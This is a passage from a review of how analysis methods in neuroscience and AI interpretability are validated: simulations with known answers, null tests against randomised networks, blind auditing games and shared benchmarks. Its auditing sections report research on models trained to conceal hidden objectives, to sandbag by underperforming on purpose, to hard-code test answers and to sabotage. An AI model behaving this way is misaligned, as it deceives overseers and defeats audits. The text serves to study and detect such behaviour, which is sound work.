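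The lack of inputs is the most important of these objections. Suppose a memory circuit's state z goes 0, 1, 1, 1 after a single pulse. In the true system, the new state is the old state plus the input, and the input is 1, 0, 0. A method that has to infer the inputs could instead fit a model with no memory that copies its input, which would then be 1, 1, 1. Both explanations produce the same activity, so only knowing the input can rule out the second. The Lorenz system has no input, so a method can't make this mistake there, and a perfect score doesn't test for it.

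For this reason Versteeg and colleagues score three things: how well a model reproduces activity it wasn't trained on, whether it has features that the true system lacks, and how accurately it infers the inputs. They cite earlier work in which models with such extra features often reproduced activity better than models without them.

Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) take a softer position in the version of *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* published by *PLOS Computational Biology*, where they describe networks trained on tasks as "a complement to, rather than a replacement for" the standard systems. They now treat chaos and the number of dimensions as separate properties that can differ between test systems, and they include a task with nearly chaotic dynamics. This seems right, since nobody knows how chaotic or high-dimensional a given brain circuit is. The change also shows how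 much the choice of test system depends on opinions about the brain. They warn that choices made in simulating a dataset can dramatically affect which models do best, and advise developers to match the simulation to the recordings they eventually want to analyse.

### How much of the score to carry over

Before applying a score from simulated data to real recordings, a tester has to know which properties of the data affect the method's accuracy and measure those properties in the recordings. If a spike sorter is sensitive to drift, for example, the simulations should cover the amounts of drift seen in real probes. Varying one property at a time, as the study of light leakage did, produces a curve of accuracy against noise or frame rate. Users can look up their own conditions on this curve, which is more informative than an average over conditions they may never meet.

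The simulation also has to include the measuring instrument and any earlier steps in the analysis. The method should be scored on data that nobody used to design or adjust it.

Even when success on a simulation carries over to a real system, a method's absolute score is the least likely part to do so. Explanations carry over better. Schütt and colleagues explain why the standard bootstrap counts noise three times, and their reason applies to any experiment with the same structure. Likewise, Lueckmann and colleagues used their simulated zebrafish to make recommendations, not to estimate the accuracy to expect on real recordings. They advise people who model real recordings to build in known wiring and to test models on unfamiliar stimuli. Rankings of methods carry over better than absolute scores but less well than explanations. The results from spike sorting suggest that a large gap between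 two methods will often persist and that a small one may not.

The discount on a simulated score has to be estimated from real cases with known answers. Suppose a sorter averages 0.90 on simulated neurons and 0.78 on 11 real ones, and its accuracy on the real neurons has a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√11, or 0.06, so the true average on real neurons could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.91, and the loss could be anything from zero to 0.25. With 100 real neurons the range would narrow to about 0.74 to 0.82, and users would know to subtract roughly 0.1 from the simulated score. The discount applies only to the sorter and conditions that produced it. In one simulated set, Magland and colleagues found that even the signs of a well-sorted neuron differ between programs, with a strong signal going with high accuracy for IronClust but not for KiloSort2.

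For most claims about mechanisms in the brain, there are no real cases of this kind, so nobody can calculate how much to lower a score obtained on a simulation. The best substitute is to run the method on several plausible simulations and use the lowest score. In the voltage threshold example, this would mean reporting a precision of 15% instead of 84% until somebody has measured how often the large noise occurs.

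## Testing a method when nobody knows the answer

Lindsay proposes testing the tools of neuroscience on trained neural networks whose algorithms nobody knows, and judging each tool by whether further experiments on the network confirm the conclusions drawn from it.

### Why not knowing might help

Lindsay accepts that testing a method on data with a known answer is a standard and important part of developing it. But people who know the answer may use that knowledge to reach it and then credit the method. For example, Jonas and Kording might have interpreted the component that followed the chip's clock quite differently if they had not had a list of known signals.

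Lindsay also worries that developers who rely on these test systems will tend to produce methods that find the simple mechanisms everyone already expects, because the systems' designers usually choose mechanisms that are easy to understand. For instance, a method could recover InterpBench's many single-function programs without being able to describe anything more complicated. Lindsay thinks networks could implement a vast range of algorithms, most of them unexplored, so she would be more impressed by a method that revealed a mechanism nobody had thought of than by one that recovered a familiar one.

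When an analysis of brain recordings leaves something unexplained, neuroscientists often attribute it to a region they didn't record or a change in the animal's state. In a trained artificial network, researchers can record and change everything, so they have to consider that the analysis itself may be inadequate.

### From an analysis to an experiment

The first step in Lindsay's procedure is to check that the network meets the method's assumptions. Some methods, for example, analyze the random variation that neurons share from one trial to the next. Most artificial networks respond identically every time, so the experimenter would have to add the variation, and the way they added it would probably determine the result.

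Her main example is a network that classifies handwritten digits to which someone has added different types of visual noise. *Demixed principal component analysis* reduces the activity of a layer to a few components. It then shows how much of each component's variation goes with the identity of the digit, how much with the type of noise, and how much with the combination of the two. Lindsay describes the possible outcomes without running the test, and grades them on four levels:

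1. **Null.** The analysis gives nothing that anyone can interpret, for example because every component mixes digit and noise.
2. **Interpretable but not actionable.** The results give some intuition about the network but are too vague to suggest an experiment.
3. **Actionable.** Some components vary with the digit and others with the noise. This suggests rebuilding the layer's activity without the noise components and checking whether the network classifies digits better.
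4. **Confirmed.** Someone runs that experiment and accuracy rises as predicted.

A method's grade also depends on the prediction being tested. Suppose the next layer's score for the correct digit is d − wn, where d is the strength of the digit component, n is the strength of the noise component, and w measures how much the noise affects the score. Removing the noise component raises the score by wn. If the network has learned to ignore the noise, w is zero and removing the component doesn't change the score. The method would stay at the third grade even though it described the network correctly.

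A wrong description can also reach the top grade. Suppose one type of noise thickens the strokes, and the supposed noise components actually track stroke thickness. Removing them might still improve accuracy on the noisy images, so the experiment would seem to confirm the wrong description. Testing on clean digits drawn with a thick pen would separate the two explanations, because only a component that tracks thickness should respond to them.

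*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point more generally. If at least one explanation predicts every result exactly, further experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. But researchers studying a large network don't know in advance which experiments will distinguish between the remaining explanations, especially if some redundant pathways matter only in certain contexts.

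*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of experiment for language models. The software samples a model's answers to many prompts, and an AI agent picks out unexpected behaviour. The agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and it described the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters a and b, the model made the error in only one of 30.

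That edit alone has at least two possible explanations. The old names may have misled the model, or any change of names might have helped. The agent also found that "upper" and "lower" triggered the error while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, which is strong evidence against the second explanation. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the agent's explanations are probably partly wrong or leave out important causes. The explanations also cover only which parts of the prompt matter, not the computation inside the network.

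Lindsay concedes that her procedure involves subjective judgements, so she asks for transparency. She wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance, report the results of all planned tests, and consider registering the plan publicly. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a confirming experiment by luck. If someone tries it on 20 networks, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Reporting all 20 results keeps readers from mistaking a lucky success for evidence that the method works. This protects against selective reporting, but the mistake about stroke thickness could still occur in a perfectly registered study.

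### Null tests and the dead salmon

A *null test* runs a method where there is nothing to find and checks whether it still reports a finding. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the scan that were significantly related to the photographs. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of tests. If an analysis tests 50,000 places and accepts a 0.1% risk of a false alarm at each, it will report about 50 false alarms when there is no real effect.

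For a neural network, the equivalent of the salmon is a network with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The researcher runs the method on the trained network and records a score, such as accuracy, then does the same with B randomised networks. If k of these score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

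p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20, it is 1/21, just below 0.05. Some types of randomisation need no retraining and very little computing.

The paper applies the test to *probes*, which are simple models trained to read some property from a network's activations. In the first experiment, probes classified passages from film reviews as positive or negative using the activations of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. A randomised network still passes on some information about which words it received, which may be enough to classify many of the passages. However, the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger study might find a real difference.

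The second experiment tested whether probes could identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only the middle layers of BERT beat the randomised networks, and by much less than they beat always guessing the most common category. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word when it enters the network, and it survives a pass through random layers.

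In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model. This time the researchers randomised the network's layers but kept its word representations. Those representations alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction. After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was about 25 standard deviations. Training therefore added geographical information, but comparing the probes with guessing would have made the layers seem responsible for a lot of information that the word representations already contained.

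What a null test shows depends on what researchers randomise. Randomising all the weights tests whether the finding depends on training at all, while keeping the trained word representations and randomising the rest tests what the later layers add. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, use a partly trained network, or rotate the activations at random, so a report of a null test should state which version it used.

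*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such false findings "a low bar". A finding that scores better on the trained network than on randomised ones reflects something the network learned, but several incompatible explanations can all pass this test. For example, the A-only circuit from the network with two redundant paths would easily pass against randomised networks that don't copy X, even though it leaves out B. A probe that passes may likewise detect information that the network never uses.

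*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* credits earlier work with similar ideas. Some early studies of probes compared them with probes on random representations. Shi and colleagues, in *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), added statistical tests to the usual measures of how well a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour. The paper describes their work as the closest existing version of the practice it recommends, which it extends to probes and other methods. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts are a related check, but in their work the method was partly random and the network was fully trained.

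### Keeping the answer but hiding it from the analyst

If the problem is that analysts know the answer, testers can hide it from them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit systematic biases in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a similar model so that others could test auditing techniques on it, as described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

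Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They note that people can play such a game only once because they know the answer afterwards. AI agents, however, can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that one of its agents found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

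AuditBench extends this to 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. The developers planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests, by training it on either conversations that show the behaviour or documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one of which also penalised confessions directly. The investigator was another language model, which could always chat with the target and in most conditions had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and a third model judged whether any of them was right.

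The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools. Those tools had an additional language model write many varied prompts for the target, and did not look inside the network. Tools that did look inside it, including sparse autoencoders, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models that the developers had penalised for confessing, these tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

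The investigator's success depended heavily on how the developers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which will be most like future systems. Because the investigator gets ten guesses, it can name common traits such as flattery by luck, so the differences between tools are more informative than the percentages themselves.

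A blind test measures the method and its user together. With sparse autoencoders, the investigator discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. For that model, the autoencoders revealed features about the format of programming problems, and the investigator asked generic questions about coding and never worked out what the model was doing. A low score could mean either that the method found nothing or that its user didn't understand what it found.

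Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often investigators accuse innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning that they concealed an ability during a test by underperforming under certain conditions. The other three had harmless but odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team, which didn't know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to study their answers and internal activity. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called all five innocent.

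Training on one correct answer restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. After the game, when the answers were known, the researchers tried more methods, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence that the team could have won, because a team with limited time can try only so many methods and settings. People who know the answer can keep adjusting a method until it gives the right one, which is close to Lindsay's worry.

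Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, but their test was easier because the saboteurs had no training in concealment. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and accused neither of the two innocent ones. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate in either study, but the contrast suggests that success depends heavily on how well the models conceal what they were trained to do.

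Teams in all these games have to identify a model's behaviour or goal, so a team can win by provoking the behaviour without learning how the weights produce it. Someone could test claims about mechanisms blind by giving analysts a mixture of networks with and without planted circuits, and scoring the circuits they report. The networks with planted circuits could come from InterpBench, with its exact answer keys kept from the analysts.

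### Which errors each test catches

| Error | Experimental confirmation | Null test | Blind test with a known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting something where there is nothing | Often, if someone tests the report | Yes | Only if the test includes innocent cases |
| Giving a false explanation of something real | Only if the experiment contradicts it | Rarely | Yes, if the answer key covers the explanation |
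| Missing something that is there | No | No | Yes |
| Letting the analyst's expectations decide the answer | Partly, if the plan is fixed in advance | Partly | Yes, as long as the answer stays hidden |
| Working on test systems but not on natural ones | Yes, if the experiment uses a natural system | Partly | No |

Lindsay's proposal has trouble with the third row because an experiment can check only what the method reported. If a network uses five mechanisms and a method finds one of them, the experiment may confirm that one, and the method would then get the top grade. Measuring recall requires knowing how many mechanisms the network uses.

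A method that works on models with planted behaviour may not help with other models, and Karvonen and colleagues found a possible case. They gave a language model a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. They counted a shift of at least 50 percentage points in the behaviour's frequency as a change, and a shift of at most 15 as no change. The predictor could also use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, or one of two systems trained to describe activations in words. Earlier researchers had used all three successfully on models with planted behaviour. In this test, none of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, whichever of the three predictors was used.

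Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, which makes it easy to spot. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt. Their tools' descriptions often included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. One tool's descriptions explicitly included the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

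The contrast with planted behaviour is weaker than they suggest, because AuditBench's results were also mixed, and sparse autoencoders helped little there overall. They allowed the tools only to read activations, because a predictor that could intervene could run something close to the real experiment. Their result therefore doesn't apply to ablation or interchange interventions. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would have done, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

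Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four published cases in which one of these tools had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, the model gave the right answer while ignoring a wrong result from its calculator, apparently because it had already worked out the answer itself. A language model given only a description of the behaviour could guess the cause in all four cases. An experiment that confirms such a cause doesn't show that the tool was needed to find it. Testers can check this by giving the same task to an analyst who has everything except the tool, as AuditBench does with its chat-only investigator.

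## What became standard practice after the microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording proposed testing analysis methods on systems with a known mechanism before trusting them on brains, but nine years later this has not become standard practice. Neuroscientists do run many such tests, but they already did so before 2017. Interpretability researchers have come closer to a shared test, mainly because they needed a way to compare their own methods.

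### Checks that neuroscientists already used

In 2016, Głąbska and colleagues published their simulated recordings from cortex and thalamus so that others could check methods against them. Brain-lesion researchers had used simulations with known answers to show that analysing one region at a time can mislead. Bennett and colleagues had scanned a dead salmon in 2009, and Kording himself had tried and failed to infer connections from the spikes of simulated neurons.

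In most of these checks, the researchers built the test system themselves and asked a narrow question, such as which cells produced a signal. Jonas and Kording instead used a device built for another purpose and asked whether the methods explained how it works. Later tests in neuroscience, such as those of spike sorters, have mostly kept to narrow questions.

Researchers have also kept calling for the basic check on data with a known answer, as Lotterhos and colleagues did in 2018 and Phadikar and colleagues did in 2026, which suggests that it was not yet standard in their fields.

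### Work that took up the critique

One paper that clearly acted on the critique is *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks From Many Partial Recordings* (Arani, Triantafillou and Kording, 2018), which cites the microprocessor study as the source of its idea of using a man-made system with a known answer. Neuroscientists can record only a small share of the neurons behind a behaviour, but they can record different neurons at different times. Arani and colleagues wanted to know whether many partial recordings can make up for the lack of a complete one. This is hard to check in a brain because the check needs the complete recording.

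Researchers trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits and treated them as brains. The smaller one had four hidden layers of 128 units, and the larger one had seven layers of up to 512. Each simulated recording included all the output units but only a random subset of one hidden layer, and the researchers typically made ten recordings. They then trained a second model to predict the output units from the hidden ones. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every recording about the same number of measurements, such as one unit over 300,000 samples or 128 units over about 2,300.

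Recording more units for less time gave better predictions. Recording about 20% of a layer at a time worked nearly as well as recording all of it. Ten random subsets of that size together cover about 89% of the layer, since each unit has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of being left out of all ten. A single small subset wasn't enough, and extra subsets helped most when each one was small. Filling in a missing value with that unit's average worked better than a more elaborate method.

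These results are useful for planning experiments, but they do not meet Jonas and Kording's request for tests of whether a method reveals how a system works. Arani and colleagues scored how well a model predicts the outputs, which a model can do without revealing how the network recognises digits. They also warn that their networks are small, have no feedback connections and learned a simple task, so a real brain might give a categorically different answer. They still believe a scaling analysis like theirs should be standard when neuroscientists try to reverse engineer a circuit.

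The course Neuro4ML also teaches the paper, using it to ask whether neuroscience works, and concludes that researchers need better methods and ground-truth systems for validating them. Zador told Science News that the paper expresses something "most thoughtful people believe but haven't said out loud". If he is right, many people who agree with the paper already held its view, so their agreement is weak evidence of its influence. Lindsay later called for tests fixed in advance instead of tests against known answers. There is therefore little evidence that the critique itself changed how people test their methods.

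### A shared benchmark for interpretability

Interpretability researchers began using known systems for a different reason. Developers often compared new methods with older ones on tasks and measures chosen for that comparison, so it was hard to tell which methods were real improvements. InterpBench, released in 2024, provided models with planted circuits for testing. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which comes closest to a common standard.

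MIB has two tracks. The circuit track tests whether a method can find the components and connections that a model uses for a task, and the variable track tests whether it can find where the model stores a particular quantity, such as the 1 carried in an addition. The four main tasks are completing a sentence with the right person's name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering school science questions. The variable track adds questions about cities.

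Researchers had already studied the name and arithmetic tasks heavily. Mueller and colleagues added the colour and science questions because researchers who keep returning to the same tasks may get better only at those. They published one test set and kept another private. To get a score on the private set, researchers have to upload their circuits or variable locations to a public leaderboard. For the name task, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test data. This makes it harder to tune a method to the test, though some of the private sets are small. The colour set has only 50 questions.

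Of the 12 columns of results in the main circuit comparison, only one comes from a recovery test. This is the AUROC on the network with the planted name-completion circuit. The other 11 show how well circuits reproduce the behaviour of ordinary language models, using the ratio

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

m is how much higher a network scores the right answer than the answer to an altered question, C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If m is 5 for the whole network, 1 for the ablated one and 4 for the circuit, then f is 3/4. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes and summarise it in two ways. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the average of f, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the average distance between f and 1, and 0 is best.

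The two scores can disagree. If the components outside the circuit were suppressing the right answer, the circuit alone might reach an m of 9, which gives an f of 2. This counts as better than a perfect match in CPR but as an error of 1 in CMD. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on a competition that used MIB, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20 on the name task with the model Gemma-2 2B, so its circuits preferred the right answer about three times as strongly as the whole model. Such circuits help to show what contributes to the right answer, but they describe the model's behaviour poorly. The organisers found no clear winner among the submitted methods, since the best one depended on the score.

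The competition also shows why one test system isn't enough. A method that traces whole paths through a network had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small, among the best results, but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where random circuits scored 0.72. The published results don't include any submitted method's score on the planted network, so they don't show whether the newest methods are better at finding a known circuit.

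### Finding variables that may not exist

The variable track has no known mechanism to check methods against. Mueller and colleagues write down an algorithm that a model might use, and a method has to find the algorithm's variables in the model's activity. For addition, the algorithm carries a 1 when the last digits add up to ten or more. A tester runs the model on 17 + 25 and replaces the activity that the method identified as the carried digit with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the method has found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

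The strongest method overall was *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns directions in the model's activity using the proposed algorithm as a guide. For the carried digit, it produced the expected answer 54% of the time on Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, and 31% of the time on Gemma. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma result no better than chance. They can't tell whether the methods missed the carried digit, the models store it non-linearly, or the models add numbers without one. In a network built to use a carried digit, a low score would mean that the method had failed to find it.

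Mueller and colleagues trained a selector to pick the most useful units from a model's raw activity, then did the same with the features of publicly available sparse autoencoders. Averaged over layers, the autoencoder features scored 1 to 14 percentage points lower in all 16 comparisons on the tasks that use this measure. This is good evidence that these autoencoders didn't isolate the variables that Mueller and colleagues had in mind, but weaker evidence about whether the autoencoders found other variables that the models use.

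A high score can be ambiguous too. In the 2025 competition, one team added non-linear functions to DAS and raised its scores on the city questions by 8 to 12 points on Llama. The organisers warn, as Sutter and colleagues had argued, that such very flexible methods might find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. The team's simpler version did about as well as its more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring. A stronger check would be to run both versions on a network known to lack the variable and see whether they still find it.

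### Rules proposed in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have proposed rules for evaluating interpretability methods in general. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, note that it lacks widely accepted standards. They propose measuring every method in five ways:

- Attribution faithfulness is whether the importance a method gives to a component matches the measured effect of intervening on it.
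- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers.
- Stability is whether the finding survives new random seeds, different settings and rewordings of the input.
- Causal validity is whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it.
- Human interpretability is whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

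The priorities within each of these depend on the type of method. For sparse autoencoders, Barez and colleagues emphasise whether the features can rebuild the model's activity and whether retraining with another seed gives the same features. For circuits, they emphasise how much of the behaviour the circuit recovers and whether it holds up under paraphrase. People who use probes should look for confounding factors and intervene on the direction the probe found. People who use *steering vectors*, which they add to a model's activity to change its behaviour, should check for side effects on other behaviours.

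Measures like these can catch some errors even when the true mechanism is unknown. In the network that copies X along two redundant paths, let M be the output when X is 1. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of M with the circuit ablated to M for the whole network. Sufficiency is the ratio of M with everything outside the circuit ablated to M for the whole network. The circuit containing only A has a sufficiency of 1, since A can carry the signal alone, but a necessity of 0, since B takes over when A is ablated. The circuit containing both nodes scores 1 on both measures. A researcher who reported both numbers would notice that A is only part of the mechanism.

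Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, with a yes for reproducibility and a maybe for the other two, while attention maps fail all three. Their main example is an imagined translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for "doctor" could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no test on similar data can distinguish the two. The model is inferring gender from profession only if the neuron represents "doctor". Sentences about male nurses or female doctors would show which reading is right.

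Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to study how training produces a mechanism, as well as what the finished model does. They note that most circuit studies look at one model, often at a single moment in its training, so nobody knows whether another seed would have produced the same circuit. They measure progress by researchers' ability to predict how training will turn out, redirect it while it is under way, and design it to reliably produce chosen properties.

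| Proposal | Controls | Repetition | Causal tests | Recovery on a known system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Random circuits | Same inputs for everyone, with a private test set | Interchange interventions | One network with a planted circuit |
| Barez and colleagues | Random directions, single neurons, random components of matched size | Several seeds, settings and paraphrases | Necessity, sufficiency, specificity and swaps | Only a possible future direction |
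| Lee and colleagues | Targeted tests that could prove the claim wrong | Same mechanism across runs and on unfamiliar inputs | Interventions with predictable effects | Not one of the three standards |
| Biderman and colleagues | Explicit choice of which differences between models matter | Several seeds, sizes and stages of training | Changes to training while it runs | Not one of the three goals |

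The most common recommendations in the proposals are causal tests and repeating the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also has the strongest requirement for controls, a comparison against randomised networks. The proposals overlap partly because Fazl Barez is an author of all three of the 2026 papers in the table.

Barez and colleagues say almost nothing about testing whether a method can recover a known mechanism. They use the phrase "ground-truth intervention effects" for the measured effects of changing a component in the model under study, which can show that the component matters without showing what it does. They mention tasks with known circuits only as one way to build future benchmarks, and they consider it an open question whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

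The other rules can't fully replace a recovery test. Tan and colleagues' rerun showed that a method can be good at reproducing a network's behaviour but much worse at identifying the right connections. Repeating an analysis also doesn't expose a mistake that the method makes every time.

### Arguments against making the test compulsory

The most obvious objection is that this testing takes too many resources. The objection is strongest where no suitable known system exists and somebody would have to build one, as Głąbska and colleagues did on a supercomputer. Where one does exist, running a method on it may take few resources compared with the alternatives. Barez and colleagues admit that measuring all five of their qualities could be prohibitively expensive for large studies, partly because it requires experiments with people. Mueller and colleagues couldn't run exact patching on their larger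 models, but they could run it on the network with the planted circuit. A method's developers could reasonably decline to build a new known system, but they have less excuse for not testing on one that anybody can download.

A compulsory test needs a pass mark, and any mark would be somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a journal had required an AUROC of 0.75 on MIB's planted network. The version of EAP that replaces activity with its average would have passed with 0.78, and the version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs would have failed with 0.71. But on the name task in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG version matched the model's behaviour much more closely, with a CMD of 0.03 compared with 0.29 for the EAP version. The journal might still have made the right choice, but one planted network is too little evidence for rejecting a method. Requiring authors only to report the score would avoid this problem,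 because readers could weigh it against the other results.

The answer key may be wrong if people worked it out by analysing a trained network. Barez and colleagues describe how Chughtai and colleagues explained in 2023 what small networks learn when trained on group operations, which are generalised versions of arithmetic. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. A method that correctly found what the first team missed would have lost points if scored against the first team's answer. Planted mechanisms reduce this risk, though even InterpBench's networks turned out to depend on components outside the planted circuit.

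If everybody must pass the same test, developers will build methods to pass it. A private test set stops them from tuning to particular sentences, but not to the one kind of planted circuit the benchmark uses. MIB covers a single planted task, the same name completion that interpretability researchers have studied for years. Any fault in a compulsory test would affect every method required to take it. In Chanin's audit, for example, one test gave a perfect sparse autoencoder a reduced score, and a rule based on that test would have misled developers.

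Finally, a strict rule could slow exploration. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's large simulation for testing them, which includes related features, dates from 2026. If researchers had waited for it, they would have lost two years of work on real models, including the failures that showed what a simulation needs to contain. But in 2024 anyone could have generated the data for Korznikov and colleagues' simplest test, which would have exposed the gap between reconstruction and recovery.

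A rule could also require recovery tests only for some kinds of claim. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier complaint by Leavitt and Morcos that much interpretability work builds intuition without making falsifiable claims. Heatmaps and pictures of what a unit responds to can still suggest hypotheses, and researchers who present them that way hardly need a recovery test. They do need one when they use the same method to claim that a model works in a particular way or lacks a dangerous mechanism. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that the model contains no deception circuit. Testing the team's method on networks with a planted deception circuit would estimate how often it misses one, though the estimate would apply to the team's model only if its circuits are about as hard to find as the planted ones.
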